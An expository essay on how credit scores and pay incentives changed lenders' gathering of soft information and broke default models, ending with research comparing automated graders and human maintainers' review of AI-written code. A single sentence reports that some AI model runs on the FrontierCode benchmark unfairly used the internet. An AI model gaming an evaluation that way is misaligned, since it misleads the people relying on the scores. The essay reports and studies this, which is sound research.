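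Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the bank ignored bad news about borrowers when it was not in the hard data. This is the most natural reading, but it may not explain all the extra defaults. Borrowers who received more than they asked for defaulted more often in both groups, and lending people more than they ask for is risky even when the lender knows them well.

The researchers also fitted a default model to the 2004 loans, using credit scores and similar facts. In 2005 it still predicted which of the fixed-salary officers' loans would go bad, but its predictions had no relation to defaults in the bonus group as a whole. The model failed on loans that were larger than the borrower had requested, or unusually large given the borrower's other characteristics, but still worked for loans of ordinary size. A model fitted to one range of loans can fail outside that range regardless of what the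 officers know, so this failure is weaker evidence of missing soft information than the rise in defaults is.

*Perverse Incentives at the Banks?* (Agarwal and Wang, 2009) almost certainly describes the same experiment. The starting date, the two leftover databases, the 5 per cent limit and the number of applications all match, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Agarwal and Wang estimate, on rough assumptions about fees and losses, that the scheme cost the bank about $6.9 million in 2005. The bank dropped the scheme early in 2006, after its risk managers noticed the defaults.

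Agarwal and Wang also report that officers in the bonus group cut the average time they spent on an application by 21 per cent, from 1.35 days to 1.06, and that loans were less likely to default if officers had spent longer on them. Agarwal and Ben-David describe a proportionally smaller change, of about three days in a wait of about 40. Since 1.35 months is about 40 days, Agarwal and Wang may have mislabelled their units. But the bonus rewarded speed directly, so faster decisions don't prove that officers asked fewer questions.

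It is harder to tell whether the officers stopped learning about borrowers or recognised the risky ones and lent to them anyway, because the two papers suggest different answers. Agarwal and Wang ran a version of the residual test and found that the unexplained part of the officers' ratings predicted default in the bonus group. Loans with the largest residuals defaulted about three times as often as those with the smallest, which suggests that officers still recognised risky borrowers but approved them. Agarwal and Ben-David, however, found no relation between the officers' ratings and default in the same group, which could mean that officers had stopped finding things out or stopped recording them honestly. The experiment is good evidence that paying for volume keeps soft information out of decisions, but it is unclear how much of that information the officers stopped gathering.

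Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper (2015) found a similar result in an experiment with loan officers at a commercial bank in India. The officers approved more applications and made worse loans when their pay depended on volume.

### Less reason to look when house prices rise

Banks can also gather less information about borrowers with no change in pay or technology. Large American banks must give the Federal Reserve their own estimate of the chance that each corporate borrower will default. In *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, Howes and Weitzner (2025) compared these confidential estimates for new loans of at least $1 million with whether the borrowers defaulted over the next two years. Like Iyer and colleagues in their study of Prosper, they used the AUC to measure how well the banks told good borrowers from bad.

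The banks did better when local unemployment was high, and worse where house prices were rising fast. Howes and Weitzner attribute the house-price result to collateral. When property is gaining value, a bank expects to lose less if a borrower defaults, so it has less to gain from finding out which borrowers will default.

Howes and Weitzner found that the effect of unemployment was stronger for new loans, large loans and loans with higher expected losses, which a bank has most reason to investigate. This is fairly convincing evidence that banks make more effort when unemployment is high, and that the effect isn't only due to troubled firms being easier to spot in a slump. The evidence is somewhat less convincing for house prices. They also found that economic conditions when the bank made the loan affected the quality of its later estimates even more than current conditions did, so banks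 that learned little at the start apparently didn't catch up.

The estimates mix hard and soft information, so they can't show which kind banks neglected when prices rose. But they show that a lender's knowledge of its borrowers can get worse while its forms and models stay the same.

### Committees that worked harder with a score

None of the evidence above comes from a bank that introduced a score and changed nothing else. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial of that change alone, which found that people worked harder when they had the score.

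The trial took place at BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose average loan was under $1,300. Its customers are mostly tiny businesses without audited accounts, so loan officers collect the facts themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunch and multiplying by the price of a meal. The officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then meet as a committee to decide on the loan. If they can't decide, they refer the case to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information, both of which are expensive.

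Over four months in eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned applications to three groups. The committee saw no score for the first group and saw the score from the start for the second. For the third, it had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

Without a score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11 per cent of applications. The score cut this by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42 per cent. With the score, committees also spent 16 per cent longer on each application, up from 4.7 minutes. Paravisini and Schoar consider whether the score was just a distraction, but the extra time went mainly to difficult cases, where it also produced more decisions.

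In the group that made provisional decisions before seeing the score, about 75 per cent of the improvement came at that stage, and members rarely changed their minds afterwards. The score used only information already in the file. Most of its effect therefore came from members knowing they were about to see it, which gave them a reason to use what they already knew. Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why. Committee members may have worried about looking like poor judges of borrowers, or felt safer making a difficult decision when a number could help justify it later.

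To see whether the bank's lending suffered, Paravisini and Schoar compared the eight branches with similar ones that had no scores. Defaults fell and profits per loan rose in the branches with scores. The officers' fieldwork also seemed to be as good as before, since scores calculated from their notes predicted default just as well.

The trial is less informative about fieldwork than about committees, though. The researchers assigned each application to a group only after the officer had finished collecting information, so the random comparison could not detect any change in that work. They had to rely on the comparison between branches, and a few months may be too short for habits to change. Committees with scores did send officers back for more information 27 per cent less often, so in that narrow sense the score reduced information gathering, apparently without harm.

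### When a score replaces effort and when it directs it

The experiments in New England and Colombia had opposite results, although loan officers sat on the deciding committee in both.

| | New England bank | BancaMia |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Officers earned a bonus for volume and speed | Committees received a credit score |
| Did pay depend on repayment? | Only indirectly, through the limit on poor underwriting | Yes, along with the number and size of loans |
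| Time spent per application | Fell | Rose by 16 per cent |
| Defaults | Rose by 24 per cent | Fell, in the comparison between branches |

The banks differed in too many ways for this table to prove that pay explains the results, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account. BancaMia's committees already had a stake in repayment when the bank introduced the score, so they had a reason to spend any effort the score saved them on cases that were hard to judge. In New England, every extra hour an officer spent on a doubtful borrower delayed the decision and risked losing a loan that counted towards the officer's bonus.

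Whether officers keep gathering information also depends on where the score gets its inputs. BancaMia's model used facts such as late payments, but also officers' impressions of how well the borrower understood the business and how organised the business seemed. An officer who stopped forming those impressions would have had nothing to enter for them. A score calculated entirely from a credit bureau's records doesn't give the officer this reason to visit the borrower. Stein's argument is most relevant when the score also determines the decision.

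Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that the measurable ones don't displace the others. The employer can then strongly reward the person doing the measurable tasks without distracting the other person. In AI evaluation, a program could check word limits and run unit tests, while a human reviewer judges only what the program can't measure.

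Many reviewers will see an automated grade beside the answer they are judging, and their circumstances may resemble those at either bank. If a company pays reviewers by the item and keeps the automated grade whatever they say, copying the grade is the quickest way to earn the money, and reading the answer closely only slows them down. Reviewers have a reason to read the answer if they can overturn the grade and their pay depends partly on whether the answer later proves correct.

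These are predictions from theory and from lending, and a developer could test them with a version of the BancaMia trial. The developer would randomly show reviewers no grade, a grade from the start, or a grade only after they had committed to a verdict. This would improve on the original trial in one respect. BancaMia's officers had finished gathering information before the random assignment, but reviewers of AI output gather most of theirs by reading, so they could be assigned before they start. The developer could then test whether reviewers read less carefully when they can see a grade, for example by planting errors that the grader had missed and counting how many the reviewers found.

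## How default models failed after lenders changed their behaviour

At the New England bank, a default model fitted to 2004 loans failed within a year of the bank changing how it paid its loan officers. The models that investors used to value American subprime mortgages failed in a similar way, on a much larger scale. An index of top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45 per cent in the eight months from July 2007. In November 2007, the rating agency Standard & Poor's changed its default model, raising predicted defaults by about 60 per cent for loans to borrowers who had documented neither income nor assets.

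Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, attribute part of this failure to a change in how lenders chose borrowers. The models relied on hard information, such as FICO scores. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they had less reason to collect other information about borrowers. Borrowers at any given score therefore became riskier, which the models could not capture.

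### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one set of incentives can fail when the incentives change. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The usual example is the relation between inflation and unemployment. In data from the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have hoped to keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit disappears. The old data were accurate, but they came from people who did not expect inflation to stay high.

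Analysts fit default models to loans that somebody approved. Suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers with a score of 600 defaulted in the 1990s. That figure covers only the people whom loan officers accepted after turning away others with the same score who seemed unreliable. If the officers stop turning those people away, more than 10 per cent of borrowers with that score will default, and a model fitted to the old loans will not predict the increase.

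### When checking stops paying

In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, a lender sees some hard information about each applicant for free and can pay a cost, $c$, for soft information. For example, an employee might spend an afternoon finding out whether the applicant's job is secure, or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. The lender decides whether to offer a loan and at what interest rate, and later sells a share, $\alpha$, of its loans to investors.

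The investors see the hard information and the interest rate, but not the soft information or whether the lender gathered any, so two loans with the same score and rate sell for the same price. Like Stein's loan officer in Little Rock, the lender can't prove what it knows.

An invented example shows how this affects a lender's decision to check applicants. Every applicant has the same credit score and wants to borrow $1 at 12 per cent interest. Ninety per cent are good risks, who repay with probability 0.95, and 10 per cent are bad risks, who repay with probability 0.50. Anyone who defaults pays back nothing. The lender can pay 1 cent per applicant to find out for certain which kind each one is.

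The expected profit on a loan is

$$\text{good risk: } 0.95 \times 1.12 - 1 = 0.064 \qquad \text{bad risk: } 0.50 \times 1.12 - 1 = -0.44$$

A lender that keeps all its loans should check applicants, because the check costs 1 cent and refusing the bad risks saves 4.4 cents per applicant (0.10 × 0.44).

Now suppose that the lender sells a share $\alpha$ of its loans, chosen at random, and that investors assume it has checked every applicant. They pay $1.064 for each loan. The lender still loses 44 cents on a bad loan that it keeps, but it makes 6.4 cents on a bad loan that it sells. Its gain from checking, per applicant, is therefore

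$$0.10\,[\,0.44(1-\alpha) - 0.064\,\alpha\,] - 0.01 = 0.034 - 0.0504\,\alpha$$

This reaches zero when $\alpha$ is about 0.67. A lender that sells more than two-thirds of its loans does better to skip the check and lend to everyone. The default rate then rises from 5 per cent to 9.5 per cent (90 per cent of borrowers default at a rate of 5 per cent, and 10 per cent at a rate of 50 per cent). Every borrower still has the same credit score, so a model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 5 per cent.

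This can happen even when investors know that nobody is checking applicants. They then pay only about $1.014 per loan and break even. The lower price makes selling bad loans slightly less profitable, so skipping every check is the lender's best choice only if it sells more than about 75 per cent of its loans. If it sells between 67 and 75 per cent, it would check some applicants and not others.

The lender itself ends up worse off. It made 4.8 cents per applicant when it checked and investors trusted it, and it makes 1.4 cents when it doesn't check and investors know it doesn't. It would gladly promise to check everyone, but investors can't verify that it kept the promise.

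Rajan and colleagues' own model has three kinds of borrower and three levels of hard information. The lender pays for soft information only at the middle level, because very good or very bad hard information is usually enough to decide the application. Checking soft information also identifies the safest borrowers, whom the lender can attract with a lower rate. Rajan and colleagues prove that full checking survives only if the share of loans sold is below some threshold, and that lending on hard information alone is stable only above some threshold. They assume that lenders cannot choose which loans to sell, but argue that lenders who could choose would keep the best loans and sell the rest, so the loans that investors bought would still get worse.

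### What happened to subprime loans

Subprime lending between 1997 and 2006 was a good place to look for this effect because the share of new loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30 per cent to almost 85 per cent. Rajan and colleagues used a commercial database that by 2006 covered more than 90 per cent of securitized subprime loans. They report results for people buying a first home to live in, using about 24,000 loans from 1997 and 615,000 from 2006.

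If lenders were relying more on hard information, the interest rates they charged should have followed that information more closely. Rajan and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation in interest rates that FICO scores and LTV ratios account for. R² rose from 3 per cent in 1997 to 14 per cent in 2000 and almost 50 per cent in 2006.

People with the same score also began to pay more similar rates. The spread of interest rates at a given FICO score shrank by about 6.8 per cent a year for borrowers with scores below 600, compared with 2.5 per cent a year for those with higher scores. This fits the theory, because soft information matters most when the hard information is poor. Rajan and colleagues still found the pattern after adjusting for other loan terms, which lenders were standardising over the same years.

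The interest rates show only the information lenders used, not all they gathered. A lender could have kept interviewing borrowers but ignored their answers when setting the rate. Lenders may also have come to trust FICO scores more with experience, which would raise R² even if they sold no loans. Rajan and colleagues reply that better scores would not make default models less accurate.

To find out whether default models had become less accurate, Rajan and colleagues fitted one to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 per cent of subprime loans on average. The model used the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and the type of loan to predict whether a borrower would default within two years, with separate weights for borrowers who had fully documented their finances and those who had not. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and used them to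 predict defaults on later loans.

| Year of loan | Actual defaults (%) | Predicted defaults (%) | Defaults missed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 11.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 33.2 | 7.7 | 25.5 |

For 2004 loans, the model underestimated the 13.9 per cent default rate by 7.8 percentage points, more than half. Borrowers who took out loans in 2004 defaulted less often than 2001 borrowers, but the model's error grew because it predicted a much larger fall in defaults than occurred. The average FICO score had risen from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004, so by that measure lenders were choosing safer borrowers.

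Part of the predicted improvement may have had nothing to do with soft information. In the model, a lower interest rate reduces a borrower's predicted risk of default, and American mortgage rates fell by about two percentage points between 2000 and 2003. A fall of that size would cut a predicted default rate of 12 per cent to about 8 per cent, even for a borrower who was no safer than before. The model's errors for 2001 to 2003 are about as large as that drop, so they are weaker evidence of lost soft information than they first appear.

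A general fall in interest rates can't fully explain the model's errors, because the model also became worse at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't. Adding a few points to every prediction would not have fixed that. On a measure of how well its predictions accounted for which borrowers defaulted, the model scored 7 per cent for the loans used to fit it, about 3 per cent for 2001 loans and 1 per cent for 2006 loans.

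### Where the errors were largest

If the model failed because it lacked soft information, its errors should have been largest for borrowers whose hard information was least informative. Rajan and colleagues found larger errors for borrowers with low FICO scores and high LTVs in every year from 2001 to 2006. Among 2006 loans, a FICO score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger. But almost any unexpected rise in defaults would produce some of this pattern. If a recession doubles every borrower's chance of default, a model that assumes no recession will underestimate the risk by 2 percentage points for a borrower with a 2 per cent risk and by 20 percentage points for one with a 20 per cent risk.

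Comparing borrowers by documentation is more useful. Some borrowers had to prove their income and assets, while others provided little or no proof, so a lender had to investigate for itself to learn whether they could repay. Rajan and colleagues refitted a separate model for each group every year, using all the loans up to the year before. The two models' errors were about the same size for 2001 and 2002 loans but then diverged. For 2006 loans, the average error was 20.1 points for borrowers with little documentation and 9.8 points for those with full documentation.

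The borrowers with little documentation had higher FICO scores on average, so the gap does not simply reflect worse credit histories. Both groups also lived in much the same places. Rajan and colleagues listed the zip codes with the most loans of each kind, and about 82 per cent of them appeared on both lists. A local slump should therefore have affected both groups.

The theory does not easily explain why there was no gap in 2001 and 2002, which Rajan and colleagues count as years of high securitization. The borrowers may also have changed. Loans with little documentation rose from 24 per cent of the sample in 2000 to 44 per cent in 2006. As lenders became more willing to waive proof of income, people with something to hide may have had more reason to apply. Lenders who failed to catch them would still have screened badly, but that is different from judging the same kind of applicant less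 carefully.

Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which checks for an effect where none is expected. They took loans with little documentation from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still sold relatively few of them, and predicted defaults using a model fitted to earlier years. The average errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, against default rates of 11 to 12 per cent. For fully documented loans, the error was about zero in 1999 and 1.8 points in 2000. So a default model could still work a year or two later when little was changing. The test can't show which of the many changes after 2000 made the model fail.

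### House prices and other suspects

A national slump in house prices, the most obvious alternative explanation, cannot explain why the model missed defaults on loans from 2004 and before. An owner in trouble can usually sell the house and repay the loan while prices are rising, but not once the house is worth less than the debt. National prices, however, did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007.

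For the later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the models each year and added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. This was a demanding test, since nobody could have known those prices when making the loan. The average error fell from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans, so house prices account for about 40 per cent of the error in 2005 and 60 per cent in 2006.

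House prices may still explain part of the remaining error, because state averages hide the worst-hit towns. The models' estimates of how house prices affect defaults also came from years when prices were mostly rising, so their predictions for a sharp fall were extrapolated. Rajan and colleagues accept that falling prices and lenders' changed behaviour may have made each other's effects worse, but they did not test this. For example, a borrower whom nobody had checked may have coped as long as the house was gaining value.

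Cheaper capital could also explain the rise in defaults. A lender that can sell its loans has more money to lend and pays less for it, so lending to riskier people can become profitable. Defaults would then rise at every score even if lenders checked borrowers as carefully as before. But careful lenders would charge riskier borrowers more, so interest rates at a given score should have become more varied, and instead they became less varied. This is a good argument against cheap capital as the whole explanation, though some lenders may have both taken more risks and checked less.

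Borrowers might also have learned to raise their FICO scores just before applying. If so, their scores should have dropped back soon afterwards. Rajan and colleagues checked this by tracking borrowers' scores after they got their loans. Drops were more common among borrowers who started with high scores, but the model had failed worst for those with low scores. Borrowers with little documentation were no more likely to see a drop than the others.

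They add that a careful lender could have spotted a manipulated score by reading the full credit report, and that missing the manipulation would therefore be a loss of soft information. This stretches the idea rather far, because if everything a lender might have noticed counts as soft information, almost any failure of a default model would count as evidence for the theory.

Some of the hard information was false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared what sellers told investors about mortgages with other records of the same loans. They found sellers misreporting whether borrowers would live in the house and whether they had taken out a second loan against it. False inputs like these can make a default model fail even when it isn't missing any soft information.

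The people applying for loans may have changed too. Breeden and Canals-Cerdá (2016), in *Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble*, studied fixed-rate mortgages from 2000 to 2009, including loans that banks had kept. After accounting for credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, unemployment, house prices and other standard factors, they still found that loans from some years were much riskier than others. The unexplained risk was correlated with demand for mortgages and with changes in their price. They suggest that when borrowing becomes more expensive, cautious people wait, and lenders choose from a riskier group of applicants with the same scores. This explanation rests on a correlation, as Rajan and colleagues' does, but it doesn't require lenders to have become less careful.

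Data on individual lenders would make it easier to choose among these explanations. If selling loans caused the errors, the models should have failed worst for the lenders that sold the largest share of their loans. Rajan and colleagues knew only the share for the whole market in each year, and their data included only loans that lenders had sold. They could therefore only compare the market-wide share with the models' errors, and both rose over the same ten years, as did house prices and much else.

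### Would more data have helped?

Refitting with more data, an analyst's usual response to a failing model, reduced the errors on subprime loans. When Rajan and colleagues refitted their model each year, the average error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006 loans, before any adjustment for house prices. But refitting could not keep up with changes in lenders' behaviour, because each year's model was fitted to data on borrowers whom lenders had chosen under earlier conditions.

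Rajan and colleagues argue that collecting a longer loan history could make predictions worse, since it mixes loans made under different incentives. They recommend that anyone using such a model after incentives change assume defaults will be higher than it predicts, until enough new loans have come due to refit it.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested default models on loans from 2004 to 2016 and found that the predictions quickly became unreliable when applied to loans from other years. This was true of both the standard statistical model and machine learning methods. It was also true after 2008, when private securitization, in which investment banks pool loans without government backing, had almost disappeared. They therefore find private securitization an unsatisfying explanation for the failures.

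One proposed explanation is that a credit score or loan-to-value ratio means different things at different times, because it cannot capture future changes in the borrower's income or the house's value. If changes in the economy are the problem, fitting the model to data from both good and bad years should help. Doing this generally made the standard model more stable, but it did little for a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees.

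Their evidence shows that default models can fail without a boom in private securitization, but it doesn't rule out securitization as a cause of the failures before 2008. A 2012 study by An and colleagues, which Kiefer and Mayock describe, also suggests that securitization wasn't the only cause. A model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 missed about 40 per cent of the defaults on loans from 2006, although lenders were already selling a large share of their loans in 2003.

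Someone relying on a default model needs to know why it failed. If a recession made the model inaccurate, data from the last recession should help to repair it. If lenders have stopped checking applicants, data from years when they did check will make the new loans look safer than they are.

The rating agencies do not seem to have allowed for the change in lenders' behaviour. When a bank turns a pool of mortgages into securities, it usually arranges for some investors to take the first losses, which protects the holders of the top-rated securities. The riskier the pool, the larger that cushion should be. Rajan and colleagues looked at pools of 2005 and 2006 loans in which at least 30 per cent of borrowers had provided little documentation. The pools where their model missed the most defaults had no larger cushions than the rest. They conclude that the agencies either didn't know that lending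 had changed or chose to overlook it.

### The dispute over a score of 620

Three years of rising defaults could have several causes. Comparing nearly identical borrowers in the same year avoids that problem, and a credit-score threshold in American mortgage lending seemed to make this possible. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, issued guidelines warning against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly different from one with 619. But if investors were keener to buy loans to borrowers above 620, lenders would have had less reason to check the borrower with 621 than the one with 619.

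*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) examined more than a million home loans that lenders had securitized between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little documentation, more than twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below. The borrowers just above 620 defaulted 10 to 25 per cent more often within two years, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The difference was between half a percentage point and one percentage point, on an average default rate of 5 per cent.

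For fully documented loans, the credit score cutoff was 600. Again there were about twice as many loans above the cutoff as below it, but defaults did not differ significantly. Lenders had less need of soft information when they had full documentation, so Keys and colleagues took the lack of a difference as a sign that lenders had neglected soft information in particular.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, think others have misread this evidence. In their account, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac addressed the guidelines to lenders and required them to look harder at applicants with scores below 620. Lenders built the rule into their software and followed it whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Borrowers above 620 would then get a lighter check and default more often, even if the lender was just as likely to keep their loans.

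To find out which account was right, Bubb and Kaufman used a database that covered both the loans lenders sold and the loans they kept. Keys and colleagues' main database did not include the kept loans. The number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not. The same was true of mortgages too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. Lenders also continued their lighter checks above 620 in 2008 and 2009, after the private securitization market had shut down.

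Keys and colleagues had anticipated that lenders might have their own reasons for using 620. They looked at New Jersey and Georgia, which passed laws against predatory lending in 2002 and 2003 and later revoked them. They reasoned that the laws made it harder to sell loans, and found that the differences at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned afterwards. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also aimed to reduce defaults directly, for instance by requiring lenders to believe that certain borrowers could repay. They also found that the laws had no effect on the share of loans lenders sold.

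The two sides also disagree about which loans to analyse together. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. They argued that the 620 rule affected sales only in the private market, so mixing the two hid the jump. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets overlapped. In their sample of loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 18 per cent had belonged to one of those companies at one time and to a private securitizer at another.

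They also object to studying loans with little documentation separately. How much proof a lender demands is part of how carefully it screens, so sorting loans by documentation sorts them by the thing under study. The same objection applies to Rajan and colleagues' comparison by documentation.

Keys, Seru and Vig continued the argument in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), using data on securitized loans and loans that banks had kept. They again found that securitization affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

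Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger case about the cut-off itself. If the default rate jumps at 620 in places where the share of loans sold does not, selling loans cannot be the reason for the jump there. And if lenders apply the cut-off even to loans they keep, comparing loans on either side of it can't isolate the effect of selling them. This weakens one test of the theory but doesn't show that the theory is false.

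Both sides agree that lenders looked less carefully at people just above a credit score cutoff, and that those people defaulted more often than borrowers just below it, despite having slightly better scores. This may be the most useful finding in the dispute about how scores affect human judgment. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders were following instructions from large buyers of loans, who used the score to tell them which applicants to examine most closely.

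### Distance from the risk

Rajan and colleagues studied the effect of a lender's distance from the risk of default, not the effect of starting to use scores. FICO scores had been in wide use since the mid-1990s, before most of the loans they studied were made. Over the next ten years, losses from defaults increasingly fell on someone other than the lender. Later rules made some lenders keep a share of the risk to reduce that distance.

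Scores helped the distance between investors and borrowers grow, because they let investors buy loans to people they would never meet. But in the invented example, a lender that keeps its loans has the same score and still pays for the check. At BancaMia, committee members' pay depended partly on repayment, and they worked harder once they had a score.

This limits how far the subprime evidence applies to AI. A developer that replaces its reviewers with an automated grader, but has to answer for the system's failures, is more like a lender that keeps its loans. A contractor that gets paid whenever its work passes the customer's automated grader has little reason to look for faults the grader will miss, so it is more like a lender that sells its loans.

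The figures above come from the January 2009 version of the study, in which lenders stop collecting soft information. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), mainly contrasts the variables that lenders report to investors with those they do not. Lenders increasingly set interest rates on the reported variables alone and ignored other information relevant to default, so the interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitization increased.

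The information a lender leaves unreported can be hard as well as soft. For example, a lender might have a borrower's bank statements, which anyone could verify, and never pass them on to investors. Investors could get these by asking, and a default model could use them. But they could not get a lender's impression of the borrower this way, because they could not verify it. The 2015 version finds that the old default model did worst for borrowers about whom soft information was most valuable, so better reporting would probably have solved only part of the problem.

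## Where automated graders and human reviewers of AI disagree

A bank can eventually check a credit score against whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. AI-written work often has no comparable outcome, so researchers usually check an automated grader by asking experts to judge the same work and measuring how often the experts and the grader agree.

### Code that passes the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of automated grading and human review of AI-written code. It used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that runs a software project's own tests on AI-written fixes. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge, or accept into the code. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes much as they would in their normal work. The changes came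 from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change. Reviewers can be harder on code when they know that an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked people how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI-written version lower and 21 rated it higher.

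METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so a rejection does not prove that a fix is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would have an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the fixes passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent of all the fixes before the adjustment, or 33 per cent after it.

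The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written fixes as often as they rejected the human ones. The true rate may be higher or lower, but the gap doesn't depend on this assumption. The maintainers rated the human changes, on average, 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable, so they probably rejected many of them over minor problems. When METR counted every fix that a maintainer rated above 80 per cent as a pass, the models' scores were still only about half of what the automated grader gave them.

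Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code. More thorough tests would catch more of these faults. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counted the results from a project that had strengthened the SWE-bench Verified tests. Of 14,446 fixes that had passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6 per cent) failed the stronger ones.

Maintainers rejected other fixes because their code quality was poor. Some were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, for example, which the tests do not measure. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, the model used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same either way, but if somebody later changes where the function sends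 its warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

METR's *Research Update*, a pilot from August 2025, had already found similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human authors' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish the ones that had passed. The pilot is weaker evidence because the reviewers were not maintainers and knew that an AI had written the code.

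METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. METR found some sign that the gap was widening over time, but the trend largely disappeared among models that were the best available when released.

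### Newer models

METR does not appear to have repeated the study with newer models, and automated scores have risen a great deal since. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 per cent on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. The score alone can't show whether maintainers would now accept nearly everything these models write or whether the tests no longer separate good work from bad.

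FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, comes closest to an answer. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and listed what they would require before merging a solution. Programs and a language model apply those criteria, and a solution that fails an essential one scores zero. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 per cent on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 per cent on a revised version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. The revision gives zero to runs that unfairly used the internet (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*), so the two scores are not strictly comparable. On a similar benchmark, Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that three leading models had tied with a "tasteful solve rate" of 34.7 per cent.

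Newer models therefore seem to be improving at the things METR's maintainers complained about, though they still have much room to improve. But no maintainer reads the solutions that FrontierCode scores. The maintainers wrote their standards into a rubric in advance, so a fault that none of them foresaw doesn't lower a model's score.

Records of which AI-written changes projects merge are plentiful, but they can't replace blind review. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) sampled 2,019 changes and found that 95 per cent had been merged by their own authors and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes by coding agents meant to make software run faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. So METR's maintainers were probably not right every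 time they disagreed with the grader.

### Tests that reject good work

Automated graders can also be too strict and reject valid fixes. This hardly affected METR's results: its maintainers looked at rejected fixes for 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one. The problem has been worse in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that developers adopted as a successor to SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in a coding benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five experienced engineers reviewed each of these and judged 249 to be broken, or 34 per cent of the 731. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. The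 true figure could be higher, since the engineers did not review the tasks that the filter had passed.

Some of the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed many working solutions. Others covered so little of the task that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers chose this second fault as the main problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents chose it for 4.1 per cent.

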